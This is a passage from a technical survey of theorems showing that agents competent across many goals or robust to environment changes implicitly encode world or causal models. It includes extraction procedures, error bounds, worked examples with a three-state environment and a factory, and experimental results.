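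For P = 0.8 and 10 tries, the bound is 0.13 for an optimal agent, 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 0.5 and 0.40 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. More tries can make up for a high failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 64 tries for the optimal agent, 128 for a failure rate of 0.5 and 640 for a failure rate of 0.9. Richens and colleagues infer that even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it keeps its failure rate below 1 on very long goals, and that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning how the environment works. When the failure rate δ is small and the number of tries n is large, the error shrinks faster, as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

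The bound is on the absolute error, and for rare events it can be much larger than the probability itself. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent after 10 tries is about 0.01, ten times the probability. The agent can therefore do well at all these goals without having learned that the transition is possible.

### Extracting one probability

Suppose that an outsider wants to know how likely L is to lead from state 1 to state 2 in the three-state environment. The true probability is 0.8. The agent starts in state 2, where both actions lead to state 1, so its first action makes no difference to where it goes. The outsider picks a number k and gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

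- Take L now. Then, in the next ten tries of L in state 1, reach state 2 at most k times.
- Take R now. Then, in the next ten tries of L in state 1, reach state 2 more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. After that, it only has to keep returning to state 1 and taking L. It can always get back, and "Eventually" sets no deadline, so it can complete the ten tries with probability 1. Whether it achieves the goal then depends only on how many of those tries lead to state 2, a number that has a binomial distribution with ten tries and a probability of 0.8 each.

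| k | At most k | More than k | Better first action | Failure rate from choosing the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | R | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | R | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | L | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | L | 0.88 |

The outsider raises k from 0 and notes the first value at which the agent chooses L. For an optimal agent this is 8, the median number of successes, and 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. For agents with a low failure rate and many tries, the published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, which would give 0.75 here. If the outsider knows that the agent is optimal, the switch at 8 also means that the probability must be between about 0.74 and 0.84.

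The last column of the table shows how a higher failure rate can make the outsider's estimate less accurate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 has to make the right choice in all four rows. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may also choose R at k = 8 and switch at 9, and the outsider would then estimate 0.9.

To extract the whole transition function, the outsider repeats this for every state, action and next state. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 tries, that takes 20,000 goals, leaving out k = 10, where "at most k" is certain. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search over k is much faster. Here it needs at most four goals per transition, or 8,000 in total. The agent never has to carry out any of these goals, because the outsider needs only its first action.

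Theorem 1 as stated requires competence on every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small fraction of them. Cifuentes puts the number of goals up to depth n at about 2 to the power 2^(nSA), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the three-state environment and a depth of 21, that number has more than 10³⁷ digits. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the proof uses only about nS²A goals.

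The same procedure can reveal what an agent expects, even if the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent makes good choices for an environment where L leads to state 2 with probability 0.3. It will switch at k = 3, and the outsider will estimate 0.3. Richens and colleagues show that their theorem holds unchanged for this case, with the agent's own model in place of the real environment and δ measuring how consistently the agent acts on that model. This version assumes from the start that the agent has a model, whereas the original theorem assumes competence in the real environment.

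### Agents with only immediate goals

Theorem 2 concerns agents that are optimal for every goal they must achieve on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability. They construct an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every action is then optimal for every immediate goal, so any policy is optimal, and the probability of a given transition can be anything from 0 to 1.

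The conclusion also holds without such ties. In the three-state environment, an agent that must be in state 2 next takes L from state 1, and one that must be in state 3 next takes R. Both choices are optimal whether L and R lead to state 2 with probabilities 0.98 and 0.95 or with probabilities 0.05 and 0.02. As with a single optimal policy, the outsider learns only which action is more likely to reach state 2.

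An agent given an immediate goal compares different actions. In the goals for Theorem 1, the first action serves as a label, so the outsider can make the agent compare two predictions about the same action. With a single try, at a depth of 3, the agent's choice shows whether the probability is above or below one half. Each further try divides the range from 0 to 1 more finely.

### The experiment

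Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. Each goal lets the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures of the same transition. If the agent is indifferent between N successes in a row and k failures in a row, then Pᴺ = (1 − P)ᵏ, where P is the probability that the transition succeeds, and an outside observer can solve for P.

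They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. The table gives the mean error of the extracted probabilities for some of these amounts.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 200 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

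Deeper goals reduce the error up to a point, after which only more experience does. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents had learned. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent tries each pair about 100 times, and its estimate of a probability of 0.2 will be off by about 0.032 on average. The model extracted from the agent can't be much more accurate than that.

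Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth tested, so Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for any of them. Small errors can cause near-total failure on goals of this kind. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.8 but an agent acts as if it were 0.79. Given a choice between aiming for 300 successes in a row and 45 failures in a row, it will choose the failures, although the successes are about 240 times as likely. Its failure rate on that goal is 0.996. The extraction still worked because the agents' choices were only slightly off. The mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was no more than 0.04.

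The agents in this experiment were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from their experience and planned with them, and the extraction procedure recovered those probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The result is good evidence that the procedure works when the theorem's assumptions fail, but the experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model contains one. Richens and colleagues mention that several recent agents accept arbitrary goals of this logical kind without further training, so someone could try the procedure on them.

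### Random policies

An agent that chooses at random might seem able to do well without revealing so much. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for random policies if the failure rate is below one half. The outsider looks for the largest k at which the agent chooses "more than k" at least as often as "at most k", and divides it by N. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N,  where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

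The limit of one half is unavoidable with these goals. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action and then completes the tries succeeds with probability 0.5 for every k. The best possible policy succeeds with probability at most 1, so the coin-tossing agent's failure rate is at most one half. Its choices still contain no information about the environment.

Below that limit, randomness makes the result less precise. With a failure rate of 0.2, a random agent has to favour the better alternative only if it succeeds with probability above 0.625. In the ten-try example, "at most 8" succeeds with probability 0.624, so the agent may favour either alternative at k = 8, and the estimate may be 0.7 or 0.8. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate would have to choose L at k = 8.

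### Agents that can't see the state

Cifuentes also extends the theorem, with the same bound, to environments that the agent only partly observes. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is surprising because such an agent can't tell when it has achieved a goal.

This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach state 1 and take L there as often as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. Random movement is therefore optimal after the first action. The agent only has to get that first choice right, which requires the transition probability and some arithmetic. The same is true when the agent can see the true state, so the proof never relies on skill at moving between states.

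Cifuentes points out that the result may not hold if the goals change slightly. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could observe nothing wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities. Moving at random would also no longer be optimal if slow success counted for less than fast success.

### Fewer and simpler goals

The goals in the original proof are long. "At most 8 successes in ten tries" is shorthand for a list of every order in which the successes and failures could occur, and the two alternatives together list all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 orders. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, a run of successes and a run of failures, much like the goals in the experiment. This reduces the number of goals on which the agent has to be competent from doubly exponential in n to singly exponential, about 2^(2nSA).

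If the probability of success is again 0.8, an optimal agent prefers one failure (probability 0.2) to ten successes in a row (0.107), and ten successes in a row to two failures (0.04). These two choices show that the probability of success is between 0.755 and 0.835, about as narrow a range as before. In general, the error falls as log N / N for an optimal deterministic agent. Cifuentes proves the same rate for failure rates below one half, using runs up to three times as long.

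These goals are simpler to write down but much harder to test. In the original goals, the better alternative always succeeds at least half the time, whereas a run of 100 successes with a probability of 0.8 each happens about twice in ten billion attempts. Nobody could find out by trial whether an agent comes within 20% of the best possible performance on such a goal. An outsider would have to know the transition probabilities already or assume that the agent is competent.

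### Average instead of worst-case performance

Real agents are likely to fail completely at some goals, as the agents in the experiment did. Nayebi therefore replaces the limit on failure for each goal with a limit on the average failure rate, δ̄, over all transitions and all values of k. The result also covers stochastic policies. To estimate a transition's probability, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" for each k, subtracts one half and divides by N.

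The proof depends on an exact formula for what a wrong choice costs. If the better alternative succeeds with probability ½ + m and the agent chooses the other one with probability w, its failure rate on that goal is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

At k = 7 in the ten-try example, m is 0.18, so always choosing wrongly gives the failure rate of 0.52 in the table, and choosing wrongly one time in ten gives 0.052. A low average therefore means that the agent seldom makes the wrong choice when one alternative is clearly better. The proof sets a margin γ, between 0 and ½, for what counts as clearly better, and bounds the average error in the probabilities by

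√( (1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ) ) / √N + δ̄ × (1 + 2γ) / (4γ) + a term proportional to 1/N

With γ = 0.25, the main terms are 1.73/√N and 1.5 δ̄.

The term with δ̄ can't shrink as the goals get deeper. Suppose an agent always switches at 70% of the tries for a transition with probability 0.8. With many tries, it is wrong for about a tenth of the values of k and fails almost completely at most of those goals. Its average failure rate for that transition is about 0.1, and the estimate stays near 0.7 however large N is. Theorem 1 excludes this agent because its failure rate on individual goals approaches 1.

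How low the average failure rate must be to show that an agent has learned the dynamics depends on the number of states. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so with 20 states a transition has an average probability of 0.05. An agent that always chose "at most k" would be wrong only when k was below the median number of successes. With many tries, its average failure rate would be about 0.05, although the model extracted from its choices would give every transition a probability of zero. With 1,000 states, this policy would have an average failure rate of 0.001. A low average may therefore be very weak evidence that the agent has learned the dynamics.

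### Bets and memory under partial observation

For partly observed environments, Nayebi defines goals by what the agent can observe, which avoids goals that an agent could achieve without noticing. In each test, the agent bets on whether a particular set of observations will follow a fixed sequence of actions, then takes those actions. An agent with a low average failure rate must usually bet correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other.

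Bets at even odds show which outcome is more likely, but not the probabilities themselves. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, that have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. An agent that knew only which outcome was more likely would be optimal in both.

The outsider can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the observations will follow with probability 0.8 and the outsider uses ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent prefers the test to the eight lotteries with chances below 0.8, so the outsider's estimate is eight out of ten, or 0.8. With K lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01,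 the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

Nayebi uses the same kind of bet to prove that agents need memory. Suppose a robot has seen whether someone unlocked a door, and now stands in a corridor that looks the same either way. Pushing the door will open it with probability 0.8 if someone unlocked it, and 0.2 otherwise. If the robot's memory is in the same state in both cases, it must bet the same way in both. Its average probability of winning is then 0.5, compared with 0.8 for a robot that remembers, so its average failure rate is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. A robot with a lower failure rate on this pair of cases must therefore have a different memory state in each.

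The theorem requires an agent to make only the distinctions that the bets test. The robot could meet this requirement by remembering a single bit. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations whose differences don't matter to any of its goals.

### Agents that are good at only some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent stays within a fixed failure rate on every goal. They argue that for any suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the goal and the current state, the failure rate will exceed any limit below 1 at some depth. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 10% less often than the best policy would. If it must achieve that goal seven times in a row, returning to its starting state each time, its failure rate rises above one half, because 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. With 44 repetitions,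 it exceeds 0.99.

This argument assumes that the agent acts in each repetition as it would if the goal stood alone, but a policy that receives the whole sequence as its goal could act differently. A much shorter goal, "eventually take L in state 1, then eventually take R in state 1", leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. A deterministic policy that depends only on the goal and the current state always takes the same action in state 1, so it can never succeed, while an agent that remembers its progress always can. The result therefore gives reason to expect that agents covered by Theorem 1 need some memory, but it doesn't show that agents with memory must also break every limit.

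Lu and colleagues instead propose examining one transition at a time. The agent chooses between the goals of exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N tries. An optimal agent prefers r + 1 if the transition's probability is above (r + 1)/(N + 1). With ten tries and a probability of 0.8, it prefers 8 successes to either 7 or 9, because 0.8 is between 8/11 = 0.727 and 9/11 = 0.818. The estimate is the midpoint of this range, 8.5/11 = 0.77.

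For failure rates below one half, the paper proves an error bound whose main term is proportional to 1/N. The table compares this bound with the other bounds for single transitions, using a probability of 0.8 and 100 tries.

| Result | Bound on the error | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, deterministic agents | √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ) | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Cifuentes, random agents | √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N | 0.062 | 0.073 |
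| Lu and colleagues, certified transitions | 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ) | 0.007 | 0.062 |

The bound for certified transitions is by far the tightest when the agent is nearly optimal. At a failure rate of 0.2, it is worse than the original bound because its second term doesn't shrink with more tries. Neighbouring numbers of successes are often almost equally likely, so an agent that is allowed some error can choose either over a wide range of r.

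A transition is "certified" if its true probability is among those that fit the agent's choices at a given failure rate. The outsider therefore needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data. They can use the method to check where the model implied by an agent's behaviour is accurate, but not to find an unknown probability.

Lu and colleagues tested this on agents that planned with models learned from limited experience, so these agents were model-based too. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent regularly fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops.

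They also prove a limit on what behaviour reveals where an agent performs badly. Suppose that an agent falls short of the best policy by more than a fraction γ on every goal in some set. For any smaller failure rate δ, an outsider can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour stays within δ on all those goals. At least one probability in the false model is wrong by more than

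(γ − δ) × P* / ((2 − δ)n)

where P* is the best possible chance of success. This guaranteed error is small. It is 0.01 for γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, P* = 1 and a depth of 21. The actual error can be much larger. The agent that switches at k = 3 when the true probability is 0.8 falls short by more than half on every goal from k = 3 to k = 7. The same choices would be optimal if the probability were 0.3, so an outsider who took the agent's competence for granted would be wrong by 0.5.

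## The theorem that agents robust to changed environments learn causal models

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent with a single objective that must keep doing well at it after someone changes the environment. The paper proves that such an agent's decisions determine a causal model of the environment, which gives the effects of interfering with any part of it. The later theorem on goals instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal.

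### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. A causal Bayesian network adds the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

Suppose each machine in a factory has a pump that may overheat (X = 1) and a valve that may leak (Y = 1). On an ordinary day, 40% of the machines have both faults, 40% have neither, 10% have only the pump fault and 10% have only the leak. One possible explanation is that heat damages valves. Half the pumps overheat, and a valve leaks with probability 0.8 if its pump overheats and 0.2 if it doesn't. Another is that a leak makes the pump work harder. Half the valves leak, and a pump overheats with probability 0.8 if its valve leaks and 0.2 if it doesn't. Both explanations give the same percentages, so we can't tell them apart with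 any amount of data from ordinary days.

The two causal explanations differ once someone intervenes. If engineers fix every pump, an intervention written do(X = 0), the pumps no longer respond to their usual causes, but every other variable still responds to its own. The share of leaking valves then falls from 50% to 20% if heat damages valves, but stays at 50% if leaks cause overheating.

A causal influence diagram adds a decision and a utility to such a network. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before choosing, and arrows into the utility show what the payoff depends on. In the factory, an agent that can't see either fault decides whether to insure a machine for the day. Insurance costs 2 and pays 1 if the pump overheats and 3 if the valve leaks, so the utility is X + 3Y − 2 with insurance and 0 without it. With insurance, the utility is −2 if there are no faults, −1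 if only the pump overheats, 1 if only the valve leaks and 2 if both faults occur.

### Which changes the agent must handle

Richens and Everitt require the agent to cope with every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It can set the value to a constant, shift it by a constant or, for a yes-or-no variable, reverse it. Repairing every pump is a local intervention, but repairing the pump only on machines with leaking valves is not. Richens and Everitt impose this restriction because someone who doesn't know the causal graph can't be sure that other interventions are possible. For example, making leaks depend on overheating would create a loop if overheating already depended on leaks.

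A mixture applies different interventions with fixed probabilities. The engineers might fix the pump on a random 30% of the machines and leave the rest alone. The agent receives a description of the mixture, including the probabilities, but unlike a learner that retrains after each change, it gets no data from the changed environment. Richens and Everitt argue that the description only makes the agent's task easier. An agent that did equally well without the description could ignore it, so the theorem would cover that agent too.

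If an intervention sets every variable, the agent needs only a description of the intervention. Causal knowledge matters when there are variables the intervention does not set.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. The factory meets this condition because insuring a machine can't make its valve leak. Classification also meets it, but most reinforcement learning, including the three-state environment, doesn't, because an action changes the state and the state affects later rewards. The second assumption is that the optimal decision depends on the environment. If insurance were free, buying it would be optimal in every environment, and we could learn nothing about the faults from the agent's choices.

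### What the theorem states

For an optimal agent, the theorem applies to almost all causal influence diagrams that meet these assumptions. The agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. These include variables the agent can't see and those that matter only because the agent uses them as evidence. Anyone recovering the model from these policies must also know the list of variables and the utility function.

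"Almost all" excludes exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes only the spread of a second variable when the utility depends only on the second variable's average. Such coincidences have probability zero if the probabilities and utilities are drawn at random from a smooth distribution.

The version for imperfect agents requires the agent's expected utility to be within δ of the best possible under every shift. This δ is an amount of utility, whereas in the theorem on goals it is a fraction of the best success rate. The agent's policies determine an approximate causal model. Its probabilities are exact when δ is zero, and the bound on their errors grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links but contains no false ones.

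Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to work out the optimal policy after any describable intervention, and for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the loss of utility grows in proportion to the error.

Richens and Everitt present the result as a more precise, causal version of the 1970 good regulator theorem. They point out that the older theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. Their own theorem, like the one on goals, doesn't show that the agent has a separate component for causal reasoning.

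### Recovering the causal direction

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether heat damages valves or leaks cause overheating. In this factory, asking the agent what it would do if the engineers intervened on one part doesn't help. Under either explanation, the agent should buy insurance if the engineers make every pump overheat and shouldn't if they fix every pump. The same is true if they make every valve leak or fix every valve.

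The outsider therefore uses a mixture. The engineers make the pump overheat on a fraction q of the machines, leaving the valves on those machines alone, and fix both parts on the rest. The agent knows q but not which machines are which. Let p be the probability that a valve leaks when the engineers have made its pump overheat. Insurance then gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average for those machines and loses 2 for the others. Buying and not buying are equally good when

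q × (3p − 1) = 2 × (1 − q), which gives q = 2 / (3p + 1)

If heat damages valves, p is 0.8, and the agent should start buying insurance at q = 0.59. If leaks cause overheating, p is 0.5, and the agent should start at q = 0.80. The outsider raises q until the agent's decision changes, then solves the equation for p. Three similar mixtures give the remaining probabilities.

| Intervention on a fraction q | On the rest | Switch if heat damages valves | Switch if leaks cause overheating |
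|---|---|---|---|
| Make the pump overheat | Fix both parts | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Fix the pump | Make both parts faulty | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Make the valve leak | Fix both parts | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Fix the valve | Make both parts faulty | 0.57 | 0.53 |

If the agent switches at the values in the third column, the outsider can calculate that a valve leaks with probability 0.8 after the engineers make its pump overheat and 0.2 after they fix the pump. The probability that a pump overheats is 0.5 whatever they do to its valve. So overheating (X) causes leaks (Y), and not the reverse. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 also gives the 40% of machines with both faults.

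The general proof repeats this for each variable that affects the utility directly, leaving that variable free and fixing all the others. The free variable then depends only on its direct causes, so the outsider learns which variables those are and how strongly they affect it. With ten yes-or-no variables that all affect the utility directly, this takes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 switching points. The proof then works backwards to more distant causes, using the probabilities already found.

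The factory example also shows why an agent needs to know the causal direction to do well. At q = 0.7, buying insurance gains 0.38 on average if heat damages valves and loses 0.25 if leaks cause overheating. An agent trained only on ordinary days can't tell which is true, however much data it has. Even if it chooses at random with the best possible odds, its average result is at least 0.15 below the optimum in one of the two cases. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one setting to another. The agent could solve the problem with data from machines whose pumps the engineers had fixed, even if it saw only how many valves were leaking.

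### Imperfect agents and the experiment

If heat damages valves and the agent may fall short by up to 0.1, it can switch anywhere from q = 0.56 to q = 0.62. The outsider's estimate of p will then be between 0.75 and 0.86 instead of exactly 0.8. Doubling the permitted shortfall to 0.2 roughly doubles the error, putting the estimate between 0.70 and 0.93.

Errors in the estimates for the pump are about three times as large, because insurance pays only 1 for an overheating pump and 3 for a leak. With a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the outsider's estimate of the probability that a pump overheats after the engineers make its valve leak can range from 0.33 to 0.68, when the true figure is 0.5. The less a variable matters to the utility, the less an outsider can learn about it from the agent's choices. The phrase "almost all" obscures this problem. The theorem still applies to a variable that barely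 affects the decision, but an outsider could recover its probabilities accurately only if the agent were nearly perfect.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They chose the joint probabilities, the utilities and the causal direction at random. Their simulated agent took the better decision unless the worse one was within the permitted shortfall, in which case it chose randomly. The recovery algorithm used only the utility function and the agent's decisions under different mixtures. In the few cases where the algorithm produced impossible probabilities, they replaced its answer with a random guess.

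The permitted shortfall was measured as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a permitted shortfall of 30%, the algorithm still found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The error also seemed to grow more slowly than the permitted shortfall.

This is good evidence that an outsider can recover the causal direction from an agent whose decisions are fairly far from optimal. But the simulated agents chose actions using the true expected utilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents that learn from experience acquire causal models. The environments were also as simple as possible, with an arrow between the two variables in one direction or the other.

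### Why changed environments require more knowledge than new goals

An agent can handle any change to the insurance contract without knowing what causes what. If the premium or the payouts change, the expected gain is still the sum of the new gains for the four combinations of faults, weighted by their probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. These four probabilities are enough for any utility that depends on the faults and the decision, but they aren't enough when the engineers start fixing pumps.

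The same is true of a transition function. Suppose the state of a machine is its pair of faults, and each day's pair has these four probabilities whatever the agent did the day before. An agent that could pursue every goal in this environment would reveal at most those probabilities, which don't show whether heat damages valves or leaks cause overheating. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, write the transition function as a product with one factor for each variable in the new state. A factor can depend on the action, the old state and other variables in the new state. In the factory, we can multiply the probability of overheating by the probability of a leak given overheating, or the probability of a leak by the probability of overheating given a leak. The two products are equal for every combination of faults, but they give different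 predictions when an intervention replaces a single factor.

This ambiguity arises when one variable affects another within a single time step. If overheating today made the valve leak tomorrow, the transition function would show how tomorrow's leaks depend on today's temperature. The transition function would also resolve the ambiguity if one of the agent's actions fixed the pump without changing the valve, because the probabilities for that action would include the effect on leaks.

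The implication does hold in the other direction. Richens and Everitt note that the optimal decisions for one utility under all the shifts determine the causal model, and that the model determines the optimal decisions for any other utility over the same variables. Robustness to shifts therefore requires at least as much knowledge as flexibility about goals does, if the new goals involve only variables that affected the original utility.

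### When the decision changes the environment

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that such agents must also have learned the causal model of their environment if they can adapt to distribution shifts. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through variables in the environment. One of their examples is an industrial robot that moves through a plant and transforms products. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives another, a self-driving car that changes the flow of traffic and the behaviour of other drivers.

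The 2025 theorem comes with an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies and can use any part of the causal model that is already known. Ceriscioli and Mohan demonstrate it in single-agent and multi-agent environments. They identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out optimal policies for the other agents in the same environment. They also apply the results to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts repeatedly without seeing the full state.

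With mediation, it matters which shifts the agent must handle. Consider a one-step version of the three-state environment, in which the agent starts in state 1 and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches state 2. Suppose the only shift is that, with probability w, an agent that would have reached state 2 reaches state 3 instead, and vice versa, whichever action it took. The agent should take L when w is below one half and R when it is above. The switching point is one half whenever L is more likely than R to lead to state 2, so it doesn't reveal either action's probability. A shift that affects only one action can reveal a probability. If a shift made R lead to state 2 with a stated probability k, the agent should switch from L to R at k = 0.8, which is the probability that L leads to state 2.

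A planner with a causal model can also handle a shift it hasn't been told about. In Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), the planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred, and updates that belief after each observation. They prove that the value function keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP planning algorithms depend on. The planner must start with the original model and a set of possible shifts, so the result shows how an agent could use a causal model but doesn't show that it must have one.

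### Agents that must work out which environment they are in

Yamin and colleagues ask what an agent must remember if it doesn't receive a description of the shift. The agent sees the current state and knows its goal, but it faces one of several environments, or "domains", that may differ in their transition probabilities. The domain doesn't change during an episode, and each goal has the same rewards in every domain.

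Their first theorem concerns two domains that share a bottleneck, a state that every sufficiently good policy reaches in each domain with probability at least ρ, at a given time no later than step T. The good actions at the bottleneck must be entirely different in the two domains, and each must be better than any other action by at least a gap g. If the agent's value falls short of the best possible by at most ε for every goal and domain, and

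ε < ½ × ρ × γᵀ × g

then the distribution of its memory states at the bottleneck must differ between the two domains. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the difference. For a bottleneck that the agent always reaches at step 10, a gap of 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.17. If the agent's shortfall is at most 0.05, someone who saw only its memory state at the bottleneck, with both domains equally likely beforehand, could guess the domain correctly at least 86% of the time.

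As with Nayebi's result on memory, a single bit could be enough to meet this requirement. The second theorem recovers transition probabilities from the memory, but it also assumes that the memory is enough to predict, to within a small error, the value of every action for a set of extra "probe" goals. These values depend only on where the next action leads. A decoder can then recover the next-state probabilities for the agent's current situation, as precisely as the probes can distinguish them. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because if a probe rewards only being in state 2 next, the value of an action is the probability that it leads to state 2. The theorem doesn't show that success at ordinary goals makes an agent store these values.

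Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor forks into one arm going up and one going down. The goal specifies which end to reach. In one of the two domains, the "up" and "down" actions have swapped effects. They trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each time. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the domain from the agent's internal activations at the fork, and a small network to predict the next state from those activations and the action.

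| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on later visits to the fork | Next-state error at the fork | Error when ignoring the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last few states and actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, states only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

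A memoryless agent that received the domain as an input succeeded every time. Without that input, the memoryless agent scored below the 0.50 it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm, because conflicting training from the two domains kept it from settling on a choice at the fork. The shortfall below 0.50 is a training problem, not a consequence of the theorem.

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the agents without the domain label. Nothing in the corridor reveals the domain, so an agent has to try an arm and see which way it moves. No agent in ForkWorld can therefore meet the theorem's standard of near-optimal performance in both domains, because the standard compares it with a policy that already takes the right arm on the first visit. The agents with memory did learn to store the domain once they had evidence of it, and their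 activations contained some information about where each action would lead. The experiment thus illustrates the theorems' conclusions in agents that don't satisfy the first theorem's premises.

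## Whether the theorems escape the lookup-table counterexample

The theorem on goals and the theorem on changed environments use different mathematics, but both support the same informal argument, which has three premises:

- Competence: the agent does well at every task in a large family.
- Recovery: an outsider can calculate how the environment works from the agent's choices across those tasks.
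- Learning: if an outsider can calculate something from the agent's choices, the agent has learned it.

The theorems prove only that an outsider can recover a world model from an agent that is competent at enough tasks. They assume the competence, and the claim that the agent has learned this model is an interpretation of the result. A lookup table could therefore avoid the conclusion that it has learned a world model if it isn't competent at enough tasks, or if it is competent but hasn't learned what the outsider calculates.

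### A table for one reward

The Q-table for the three-state environment isn't competent in the sense the theorem requires. It has no input for a goal, so to test it on the theorem's goals we have to let the agent ignore the goals. Suppose it always takes L, which is optimal for its own reward. Given a choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in ten tries of L, it always commits to "at most k". When k is 0, this succeeds only if all ten tries fail, which happens about one time in ten million, while the alternative almost always succeeds. The theorem's bound on the error is then about 400, which is uninformative because an estimated probability can't be off by more than 1. The outsider's procedure would return an estimate of zero for every transition.

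A planner with a value-equivalent model can at least accept new goals, but it does badly at some of them. If L always leads from state 1 to state 2 in its model, the planner expects every try of L to succeed and chooses "more than k" for every k from 0 to 9. From these choices, the outsider would estimate a probability of 1 instead of 0.8. The planner's failure rate is 0.88 at k = 9, and above 0.9999 with 50 tries and k = 49.

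These agents are optimal for the single reward they were built for. The theorems assume much more than that, so they don't apply to these agents. The Q-table therefore isn't a counterexample, even though it contains no hidden model.

### A table for every task

A harder case is a table with an answer for every task. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries per transition, the outsider needs the agent's first action for 100,000 goals, 50 for each of the 2,000 transitions. At one bit per answer, the table is 12.5 kilobytes. To carry out the goals, the agent also needs a way to return to the state it is testing. A list of 400 actions is enough, one for each pair of current state and destination.

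This agent looks up the goal in a table and reads off L or R, without predicting a next state or comparing two plans. It is still competent at all the goals the proof uses, and the outsider can recover the transition probabilities from its answers.

However, for each transition, an optimal agent's 50 answers switch from R to L once, so the switching point determines them all. Dividing that point by 50 gives the transition's probability to within 0.02. The table is therefore a world model by the definition based on bounded error, although it uses 100,000 bits when storing only the 2,000 switching points would take about 11,300.

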